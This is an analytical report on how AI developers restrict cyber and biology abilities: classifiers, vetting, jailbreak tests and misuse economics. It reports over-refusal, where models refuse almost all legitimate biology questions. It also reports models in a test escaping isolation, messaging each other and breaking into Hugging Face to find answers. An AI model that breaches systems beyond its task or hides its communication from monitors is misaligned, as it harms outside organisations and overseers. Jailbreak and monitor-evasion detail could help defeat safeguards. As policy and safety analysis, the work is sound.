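Google, by contrast, let any developer using the Gemini API loosen or turn off its filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, according to its 2025 documentation. Developers did not have to be vetted first. Google kept other protections fixed, such as those against content that endangers children, and turning off the adjustable filters did not remove the model's trained refusals. These settings mainly let developers suit the model to an audience, so that a crime novelist's writing tool can be less strict than a homework app.

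Google also restricted Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental cybersecurity model announced in April 2025, to selected organisations and professionals for research. Google presented it as a specialist model with access to current threat information, not as Gemini with fewer guardrails.

xAI, which develops Grok, set out a plan for tiers in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. The company wrote that it might offer the full functionality of a future Grok only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies, and that it might apply different controls to consumers and to businesses. It also described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons.

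These documents predate Gemini 4 and the current Grok models. They show that Google and xAI had considered or tried restricted access by 2025, but not whether either company now gives vetted users a version with fewer guardrails, or which of Google's filters developers can still adjust.

### Diverting, refusing and vetting compared

Diverting a request to another model makes a false positive less harmful. Someone who asks Fable about a blood test and gets an answer from Opus 5 loses very little, and Anthropic argues that this is far better than a refusal. Diverting also makes it easier for a company to block too much. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests diverted, which would have been much harder to justify if users had received no answer. This mainly hurts specialists who need the stronger model. Anthropic still advises against using Fable for professional biology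 research and drug development.

A refusal trained into the weights still works if the outside checks fail. OpenAI seems to rely on this more than Anthropic does. With its system-level guardrails off, GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses nearly all advanced hacking requests. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 built a working exploit in most trials of the Firefox test, and Anthropic says those results reflect what approved security users can get. The companies used different tests, so the results cannot show which model refuses more, but they suggest that Anthropic uses classifiers to block much of what OpenAI trains its model to refuse.

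That makes Anthropic's system easier to adjust. The company can retrain a small classifier in weeks, as it did for biology, or lift one set of limits for one customer without training another large model. But the design also means that if an attacker gets past Fable's classifiers, the model behind them may refuse fewer harmful requests.

Vetting gives a company more information about a user, but it only helps people the company has approved. In June Anthropic diverted most biology requests and said that some researchers would be able to join its biology programme in the coming weeks. When it released Fable 5.1, after the August update, it had enrolled only the first participants. In the meantime, most professional biologists could not use Anthropic's best public model for biology.

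## How much misuse do the guardrails stop, and how much legitimate work do they block?

A guardrail can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one, which is called a false positive. A classifier scores how suspicious each request looks, and the company chooses the score at which to block. Lowering that cut-off stops more attacks but also interrupts more honest users, and raising it does the opposite. Better training can reduce both kinds of error.

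A high score on a jailbreak test can be misleading, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, refused 87.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

### How well the guardrails resist attack

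GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Astra's gain on the cyber test was much smaller, from 59% to 91.5%. Sol's biology figure doesn't reflect the classifiers that someone trying the same prompts on the public version would also have had to get past.

The classifiers also miss some attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples in a test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI deliberately made the set hard, with many borderline cases, so the system probably misses a smaller share of ordinary harmful traffic. The lower figure for cybersecurity is unsurprising, because criminals and defenders can make similar requests.

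An attacker has to get past all the layers at once, so the most useful tests are run on the complete system. Testers mainly look for universal jailbreaks, because an attacker who has one doesn't need a new trick for every step of an operation.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has repeatedly found jailbreaks for OpenAI's models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI provided. With GPT-5.6, the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them over several rounds. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to lose no skill. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before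 launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI showed the institute's testers the exact wording of the policy, the reasoning of the model that judges suspicious content, and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged, none of which a criminal would have. Without this help, an attacker would presumably need much longer than a few hours. It is hard to say how much longer, and how reassuring the public system is depends heavily on the answer.

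OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. It tested the best one it found on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI added more protections it solved none. One likely reason the safeguards stopped the attack on most tasks even before the fix is that each task can take hundreds of steps, and the classifiers can detect the attack at any of them. The final 0% is much less informative because it covers only the attack that OpenAI had studied in order to block it.

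Attackers had less success with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The outside testing organisations Anthropic engaged had not found one for long hacking tasks either. One partner sent Fable single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable complied with none, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

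A thousand hours is about six months of work for one person, and a government or a rich criminal group could easily spend more. The result is also statistically weaker than it sounds, because testers who find a universal jailbreak once every 330 hours on average would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. The bounty is good evidence that ordinary testers couldn't find such a jailbreak quickly, but poor evidence about what a dedicated expert team could do. The institute's partial success in a short time is probably a better guide to that.

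Tests of Astra in September went better for OpenAI than those of GPT-5.6. Four private organisations attacked its safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, and the cyber jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer produced working exploits. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got help with exploit development, and it added protections against them. OpenAI judges a jailbreak by how much prohibited help it unlocks and how much skill the model keeps while jailbroken, so Astra may still have given the four organisations some harmful answers.

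A test of the whole system can also miss a weak layer inside it. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the versions with production safeguards refused every request on one benchmark of dangerous biology tasks. With the biology classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier models had refused all of them without the classifiers. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused 100% with the classifiers off.

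Tests of the production version alone would have shown a perfect score both before and after the fix. But if an attacker had got past the classifiers, the early version of the model would have refused almost none of these tasks. The weakness would also have mattered for trusted access, because a company may switch off classifiers for approved users and rely on the model to refuse the worst requests.

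The UK AI Security Institute's wider record suggests that guardrails make misuse harder but not impossible. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. It also found that, for some kinds of malicious request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. Anthropic likewise thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

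None of these results measures how much real misuse the guardrails prevent. To measure that, a company would have to know what the people it blocked intended to do and whether they got the same help elsewhere. Jailbreak tests don't include the amateur who gives up after one refusal, and there may be many more amateurs than experts. The tests therefore probably understate how well guardrails deter casual misuse, and better reflect how guardrails hold up against a determined user.

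### Why repeated tries matter

A refusal rate of 91.5% describes single attacks, but an attacker can keep trying. Suppose, as an illustration, that Astra had a 91.5% chance of refusing each attempt, regardless of earlier attempts. The chance that it refused ten in a row would be 0.915^10, or about 41%, so at least one would get through about 59% of the time. After 52 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success would pass 99%.

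Real attempts aren't independent like this. If a model refuses a prompt because it detects what the user wants, it will probably refuse the same prompt again. In the extreme case, 8.5% of attacks would always work and the rest never would, so repeating one attack ten times would be no better than trying it once. The 59% figure is therefore too high for an attacker who just repeats a prompt.

The 8.5% success rate may be too low for a skilled attacker, who can learn from each refusal and change the next attempt, as the UK institute's experts presumably did. Once an attack works, the attacker can also reuse or share it, and the success rate then has little to do with the original 8.5%. However, OpenAI measured the 91.5% figure without the production classifiers, which would lower the success rate.

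OpenAI has a separate test that accounts for some of this. Automated attackers talk with the model, respond to its answers and change their strategy. If the attackers get ten attempts, for example, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better on this test than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those used in its training.

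Account monitoring is important because it can detect a pattern across repeated attempts. In the illustration, if the company closed the account after three refused attempts, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 59% to about 23%, although the model would be no harder to jailbreak. The benefit would shrink if the attacker could open another account, so monitoring works best when new accounts are hard to get.

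Anthropic uses its 30-day record of traffic to help catch attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives.

### Why most flagged requests may be harmless

If some attacks get through, a company could make its classifiers stricter. But harmful requests are probably rare, so even a small error rate on harmless requests produces many false alarms.

Even when a classifier sounds very accurate, most of the requests it flags can be harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company receives 1 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones (1% of 999,900), so fewer than one flagged request in a hundred is harmful.

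Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would still leave about 1,000 false flags alongside the 95 correct ones. The share of requests that are harmful matters more. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the original classifier would make 9,500 correct flags and 9,900 false ones, so almost half of its flags would be correct.

This helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both use a first check that takes little compute, followed by a more careful one. The first check removes most of the harmless traffic, so harmful requests are much more common among those that reach the second. In the illustration, a second classifier with the same error rates would reduce the 9,999 false alarms to about 100 and still catch 90 of the 100 harmful requests. That assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. If one wrongly flags a request, such as a question about how a piece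 of malware works, the other often will too.

A guardrail can be worth having even if most of its flags are wrong. Interrupting about 10,000 people might be justified if each of the 95 harmful requests it catches could lead to a serious attack, especially if most of those people get an adequate answer from a weaker model, but not if most of the 95 requests would have come to nothing. Judging the guardrail therefore requires estimates of the harm it prevents and the harm it causes, as well as its error rates.

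Company announcements have the same problem. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models, but much of the extra activity could be legitimate dual-use work. OpenAI expected some friction for harmless users and let them retry a prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT and Codex.

### Who gets blocked

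When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes any sessions in which the classifiers were right, so it isn't a false-positive rate. The share of requests that triggered a fallback may have been much lower, because a session can contain many requests. The average also doesn't show how much more often some users are blocked than others.

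*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects outside evaluators' results on standard tests from the days after launch, which show this unevenness more clearly. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, found that Fable fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist using Fable in June would therefore have seen far more fallbacks than someone using it to write contracts.

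Vals AI also measured how much the blocking lowered Fable's scores. It scored Fable once with Opus answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's overall index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. A scientist using Anthropic's apps would have lost far less, because Opus automatically answered the blocked questions there.

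Anthropic has narrowed its biology blocks since then, so these results describe Fable at its strictest. They are still useful for interpreting any average that a company publishes, because a model can block few requests overall and be almost unusable for a few professions.

Security professionals appear to be the other group most affected, judging by the complaints Axios reported and OpenAI's low completion rates without trusted access. Nobody has published a comparable count of the working days lost to these refusals, or of how often defenders get past a refusal by rewording the request.

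OpenAI expected its checks on Astra to slow, pause or stop some harmless tasks, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor for unrequested actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

Honest users are more likely to be wrongly interrupted on long tasks, because each step is another chance for the guardrails to make a mistake. If a monitor wrongly stopped one step in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, it would interrupt about 10% of jobs that took 100 steps. An interruption late in such a job is also worse than a refused question, because the user may have waited hours for a result and has to work out what the agent had finished. A company that reports only how many messages its guardrails flag could easily make the effect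 on agents look smaller than it is.

### What outside evaluators could not measure

The blocks on Fable 5 also made it harder for outsiders to measure the model's capabilities. Anthropic's coding tool recorded switches to Opus in a separate log instead of in the answer, so an evaluator who didn't check the log could credit Fable with Opus's work. Evaluators also had to choose between measuring Fable alone and measuring what a customer would get, and not all organisations made the same choice.

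On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, the choice of whether to count diverted tasks slightly changed the comparison with a competitor. Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of those it completed without help from Opus, one point behind GPT-5.5. With the tasks diverted to Opus included, it passed 22.0% and was two points behind. The 22.0% figure describes the product Anthropic was selling, while the 22.8% figure is close to a measure of the model itself.

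Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule led the ARC Prize Foundation to decline to run its verified tests of abstract reasoning on Fable. The foundation keeps some of its questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, and it did not want to hand them over under that rule, even though Anthropic promised not to train on them. A measure meant to catch attackers therefore left the public without an independent result on a subject unrelated to hacking or biology.

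*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable's abilities directly. That seems too strong for most subjects, because the overall Vals score changed so little. It is much closer to true for biology and cybersecurity, where the public most needs independent measurements because the case for restricting the model depends on its abilities in those fields. Anthropic can also adjust its classifiers at any time, so a published score may soon be out of date.

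Developers can reduce the problem by giving selected evaluators special access. OpenAI gave SecureBio versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with the biology classifiers off, and one version with no biological safeguards. This access let SecureBio measure the model's skill separately from its refusals and find the weak layer. But the developer decides who gets this access and when. SecureBio had less than three weeks between receiving the first version and delivering its final report.

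### Have recent models improved on both?

OpenAI has run the same kind of biology test on five successive models, so its results show the trade-off between the two errors unusually clearly. The table gives the share of severe requests that each model handled safely and the share of harmless requests that it did not refuse. Both figures are for the model alone, without classifiers.

| Model | Severe requests: safe response | Harmless requests: no needless refusal |
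|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.8% |

After GPT-5.2, each new model did better than the one before it on one measure and worse on the other. GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused far more harmless requests. The next two models refused fewer harmless requests but were slightly less safe, and Astra was safer again but refused slightly more harmless requests. Over more than one release, however, both measures have improved. Astra is better than GPT-5.5 on both, and much better than GPT-5.2.

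SecureBio found a less favourable trade-off when it tested Astra's safeguarded configuration on a different set of biology questions. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

Whether this was an improvement depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 100 of 1 million biology requests were harmful and that SecureBio's rates applied to all of them. Astra would refuse about 17 more harmful requests than Sol and about 37,000 more harmless ones. The real numbers would differ, because ordinary biology questions are probably easier to classify than test questions. But when nearly all requests are harmless, raising the refusal rate for harmful ones by 17 percentage points can mean blocking far more legitimate work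 than misuse.

Outside biology, OpenAI reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. The tests used difficult conversations drawn from real use and from human testers. The results are encouraging evidence about the model's training but weaker evidence about what users experience, because OpenAI ran its benchmarks of this kind without the system-level guardrails, which cause many of the blocks.

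For hacking, the guardrails did not clearly get better at both stopping misuse and allowing legitimate work. Astra resists jailbreaks far better than Sol, but without trusted access it also completes fewer requests for proof-of-concept exploits. Some of those requests come from criminals and some from defenders, and the test results don't separate the two. OpenAI chose to be cautious with a more dangerous model, so a fall in completed requests doesn't by itself mean that its classifiers got worse at telling criminals from defenders.

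Anthropic has gone furthest in reducing blocks without reporting a loss of protection. Fable 5.2's safeguards block about 55% fewer requests, and if they are as robust as the company believes, they block less legitimate work without letting through more misuse. But the drop doesn't show that the classifier became more accurate, because the company may have decided to permit more. The figure also covers all blocked requests, not just harmless ones.

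Jailbreak resistance can get worse from one release to the next. It declined with GPT-6.2 Astra, which led OpenAI to adjust the model's refusals. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting the problem plainly but says it has been only partly mitigated.

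## What would change if the hacking abilities were open to everyone?

If OpenAI and Anthropic gave every user the hacking help they now keep for vetted customers, without releasing the model weights, more criminals would get working exploits, but so would more of the people who find and fix flaws. This would make the world safer only if the defenders prevented more damage than the attackers caused. A calculation with invented numbers can't settle whether they would, but it helps show what the answer depends on.

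### Harm and benefit as a sum

The added harm is four numbers multiplied together:

new users × share who would attack × added chance of success × damage per successful attack

The added benefit is the damage that newly admitted defenders would prevent:

flaws fixed sooner × share that attackers would have exploited × damage per exploited flaw

The model's uplift is how much it raises the chance of success. Among defenders, opening the hacking abilities to everyone would benefit only those whom vetting now excludes, because approved defenders already have the model's help.

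Suppose 1 million people gain access and 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100 people, attack someone. If the model raises each attacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points, five more attacks will succeed. If each causes $10 million of harm, the total is $50 million. Suppose also that the new defenders fix 10,000 flaws sooner than anyone would have otherwise. If attackers would have exploited 0.5% of those flaws, and each attack would have caused $1 million of harm, the fixes prevent 50 attacks and $50 million of harm.

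In this illustration, opening access makes no difference overall. Changing one input at a time gives very different results.

| Change to the illustration | Added harm | Added benefit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | $50m | Even |
| 1 user in 100,000 attacks | $5m | $50m | $45m better |
| 1 user in 1,000 attacks | $500m | $50m | $450m worse |
| The model adds 1 point of success | $10m | $50m | $40m better |
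| Each attacker tries 20 targets | $1,000m | $50m | $950m worse |
| 1 successful attack in 100 costs $10 billion | About $550m | $50m | About $500m worse |
| Attackers would have exploited 2% of the flaws | $50m | $200m | $150m better |

Admitting twice as many new users would probably produce about twice as many attackers and twice as many fixed flaws, so it wouldn't change whether the net effect is good or bad. The share of users who attack matters more because it affects only the harm, and it could easily be ten times higher or lower than the illustration assumes. That share would also depend on the policy, because a model known to write exploits for anyone would attract people who want exploits. Its new users would probably include a larger share of attackers than its existing ones.

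The basic formula also assumes that each attacker makes one attempt. This is a poor assumption for software that can work on many targets at once, though it was reasonable when an attack took weeks of skilled work. The damage figure can mislead too, because it is an average and a rare disaster can account for most of it. In the $10 billion row, 99 attacks in 100 still cost only $10 million each.

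### What the models would add to an attacker's chances

Tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that the added chance of success could be well above 5 percentage points, at least when nobody is defending the target. In OpenAI assessments led by security experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in both a browser and an operating system with extra protections, and turned them into working attacks.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have learned about the flaws used in that test during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two unreported flaws that were not part of the test. OpenAI ran these benchmarks with Daybreak Blue access, so the results are closer to what the public would gain than to what standard Astra provides.

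Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar jump when it gave both models challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Both did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI. The smallest of the three gains, 15 points, is still three times the figure in the illustration.

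Irregular also runs CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. Astra's average success rate was 59%, against 27% for Sol. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, listed scores on the same benchmark: 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, the model that answers Fable's diverted hacking requests. If the benchmark has not changed since then, Astra is well ahead of the first Mythos 5, which was more than twice as successful as Opus 4.8.

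The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most striking result on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from a security firm. It follows many recommended defence practices and, unlike AISI's earlier networks, has no deliberately planted way in. The testers connected each model to the network with the sole objective of gaining administrative control of the research systems, and let it choose how.

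GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in 12 straight runs only about 3% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra is very reliable on this network. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). No model had completed AISI's small, weakly defended network until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

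Many of AISI's caveats describe ways the test was easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automated protection, but no people or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A security team that noticed strange activity could have stopped some of these attacks in the first few hours.

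But real companies can also be easier targets than Zero Energy, because they have old systems that nobody maintains and staff whom an attacker can deceive. AISI expects that a larger budget or a person directing the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and estimating the effect of opening these abilities to everyone requires that figure.

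Assuming one attempt per attacker is misleading, because an attacker could afford many. At the median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 59 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if real-world defences cut the success rate to 5%, an attacker could expect about three successes. A company could close the account after the first few attempts, but only if it kept monitoring for misuse after opening the hacking abilities to everyone.

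Epoch AI reached a more mixed conclusion about Mythos Preview. Its index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development. The evidence of progress in finding flaws was much less clear. Earlier models were already good at it, and Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily checked code library, and raised four false alarms.

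GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several benchmarks, and its release didn't lead to a catastrophe, so some people thought the fears about Mythos were exaggerated. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 with its guardrails on. Epoch also attributes part of the apparent match to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview and to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The uplift also depends on who is using the model. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggested that AI-powered security work might depend more on how well people direct and check the models than on fully autonomous hacking. An unnamed person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) already saw the skill barrier falling, because Mythos could find more with a weaker prompt than earlier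 models could. The models in the Zero Energy runs had even less direction, because they were given only a goal. A beginner gains the most from a model that can work this way, because an expert could already do some of the work. Skilled groups would still benefit from its speed, and they probably choose more valuable targets.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Criminals and governments already use AI to attack real organisations, though how often they do so is less clear from public records. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that a comparable rise in attacks had not yet appeared.

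By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were using tools, originally built for authorised testing, that direct AI agents through an intrusion. One such tool was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

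The rise began in the month OpenAI released Astra, but the NCSC attributes it largely to easily available attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Some attackers are evidently reaching commercial models through these resellers, using accounts that are not their own. Official public access would raise their chance of success less than it would for someone without such a route.

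The NCSC also found that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI made attacks faster, more thorough and cheap to run at scale. This fits the forecast in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not change their goals.

The Zero Energy result weakens one argument for opening the stronger models, which is that criminals are already doing well without them and the remedy is ordinary maintenance. The network followed many of the practices that the NCSC recommends, and the models still got in. A careful organisation that is fairly safe from today's attackers would be less safe if anyone could rent a model that can break in on its own. Opening the strongest abilities would therefore probably increase the danger most for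 well-defended targets, such as banks and power companies, where a successful attack does the most damage.

Nobody can estimate that damage with much confidence. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This is a forecast, not a record of losses, but attacks of this kind could push the average far above $10 million.

### What the excluded defenders would gain

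Those excluded by vetting include independent researchers, small companies and volunteers who maintain free software. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere," as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. His view carries some weight because his company had just suffered the kind of harm that guardrails are meant to prevent. But an AI company could admit many more defenders without admitting everyone, so his argument supports faster and wider vetting at least as well as it supports ending vetting.

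Approved defenders have found the restricted models useful. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, said frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners, 21 notable organisations recorded serious flaws at 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI warns that money might explain much of this increase, since Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free usage. A volunteer who had the model but not the free usage, or not the time to read its findings, would probably fix far fewer flaws.

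Much of what defenders need is also available already. Anthropic has let everyone use Fable to search source code for flaws since Fable 5.1, so opening the remaining abilities would mainly add exploit development and penetration testing. These would help defenders confirm and rank the flaws they find. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. But attackers could use the same abilities to build the exploits that do the damage.

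This difference makes the benefit smaller than it first appears. If excluded defenders can already find 8,000 of the 10,000 flaws with public models, opening the remaining abilities to everyone brings forward only 2,000 fixes and prevents $10 million of harm instead of $50 million. The 8,000 is another invented number. It would be lower for people who study compiled software, which Fable still won't scan for them, and for professional testers, who need exploits for most of their work.

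### Whether a delay helps defenders

Companies that restrict these models usually defend the restriction as temporary. OpenAI argues that attackers will increasingly use AI for fast, fully autonomous attacks and that defenders have less and less time to prepare, so it gives defenders the abilities first. IAPS's policy memo *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing as a "differential access" programme based on the same principle. The head start may be short, since AISI found that recent open models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

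A head start helps only if defenders use it to get patches installed. The record number of patches over the summer is good evidence that software makers have been using the time. Attacks had not risen to match by September, but that is weaker evidence, because attackers may have taken longer to adopt the new tools.

Finding flaws has become much faster, but repairing them still requires people to agree on a fix, test it and install it. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, three critical ones in a database and at least five in a mobile operating system. OpenAI was still working with partners and maintainers to fix them. It described only one completed repair, Google's fix for a serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It did not report how long the other repairs would take, but fixing 400 flaws is a lot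 of work for any team of maintainers.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has explained why AI speeds up attackers more easily than defenders. An automated system can tell whether an attack has worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch can take down the company's network and may be as disruptive as the attack it was meant to stop, so a person has to approve each change. Martin reports that Chismon doesn't think automated defence can be relied on yet. If Chismon is right, giving both sides the same model at the same time would favour attackers, at least for a while.

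Another invented example shows what a delay might achieve. Suppose widely used software contains 1,000 flaws that a new model could find, and vetted defenders fix 100 a month. After six months, 400 remain. But if a third of users have not installed any of the fixes, they are still exposed to all 1,000. Averaged over all users, the delay has reduced exposure by 40%, instead of the 60% it would have been if everyone had installed the fixes. Publishing a fix can also draw attackers to the flaw, which increases the risk for anyone slow to install it.

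Companies could increase the benefit by patching faster. Epoch AI concluded in June that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, defenders would need to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI had changed the risk for every organisation. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The need for this advice suggests that many organisations take far longer to patch.

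Waiting to release the model also prevents excluded defenders from using it on their own systems. Vetted companies will find many of the flaws in a popular browser, but probably nobody in Project Glasswing is reading the code that runs a small hospital's booking system. The defenders of such systems lose the most from a long delay, and they benefit from it only when someone fixes flaws in software they share with everyone else.

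Delaying open access by some months seems worthwhile for a model that is much better at hacking than anything attackers can get elsewhere. The case for delay weakens as other models catch up, because the amount that access would add to attackers' chance of success falls towards zero, while excluded defenders still miss out on the benefit. By that reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol is a much better candidate for opening than GPT-6.2 Astra.

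### Attacks that nobody asked for

The calculation so far covers only harm from malicious users. A model with strong hacking skills can also break into systems on its own while working for an honest user. The clearest example is OpenAI's accident with Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. It meant most of the models to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They gained control of several of its systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, though Sol also took part.

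No one had told the models to attack anyone outside the test. OpenAI's investigation found that they kept going when tasks appeared impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed in their messages. Some models already had the answer they needed but wrongly assumed that the scoring system required more. The break-in did not improve their scores.

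OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert on June 27, about two weeks before the models got in. OpenAI didn't connect the models' activity to Hugging Face until July 20, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in. The models also reached the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account at another service.

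In similar accidents over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means. During a routine AISI test, agents running Mythos 5 also took sustained action against real people and organisations. The testers were experts who knew that the models were dangerous. Members of the public would have less experience of containing them, and most would have nobody watching the logs.

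OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and surrounded them with tempting security systems that were off limits. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of runs. Astra never tried, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI cites this as part of its evidence that Astra stays within its authorised scope far more reliably than Sol.

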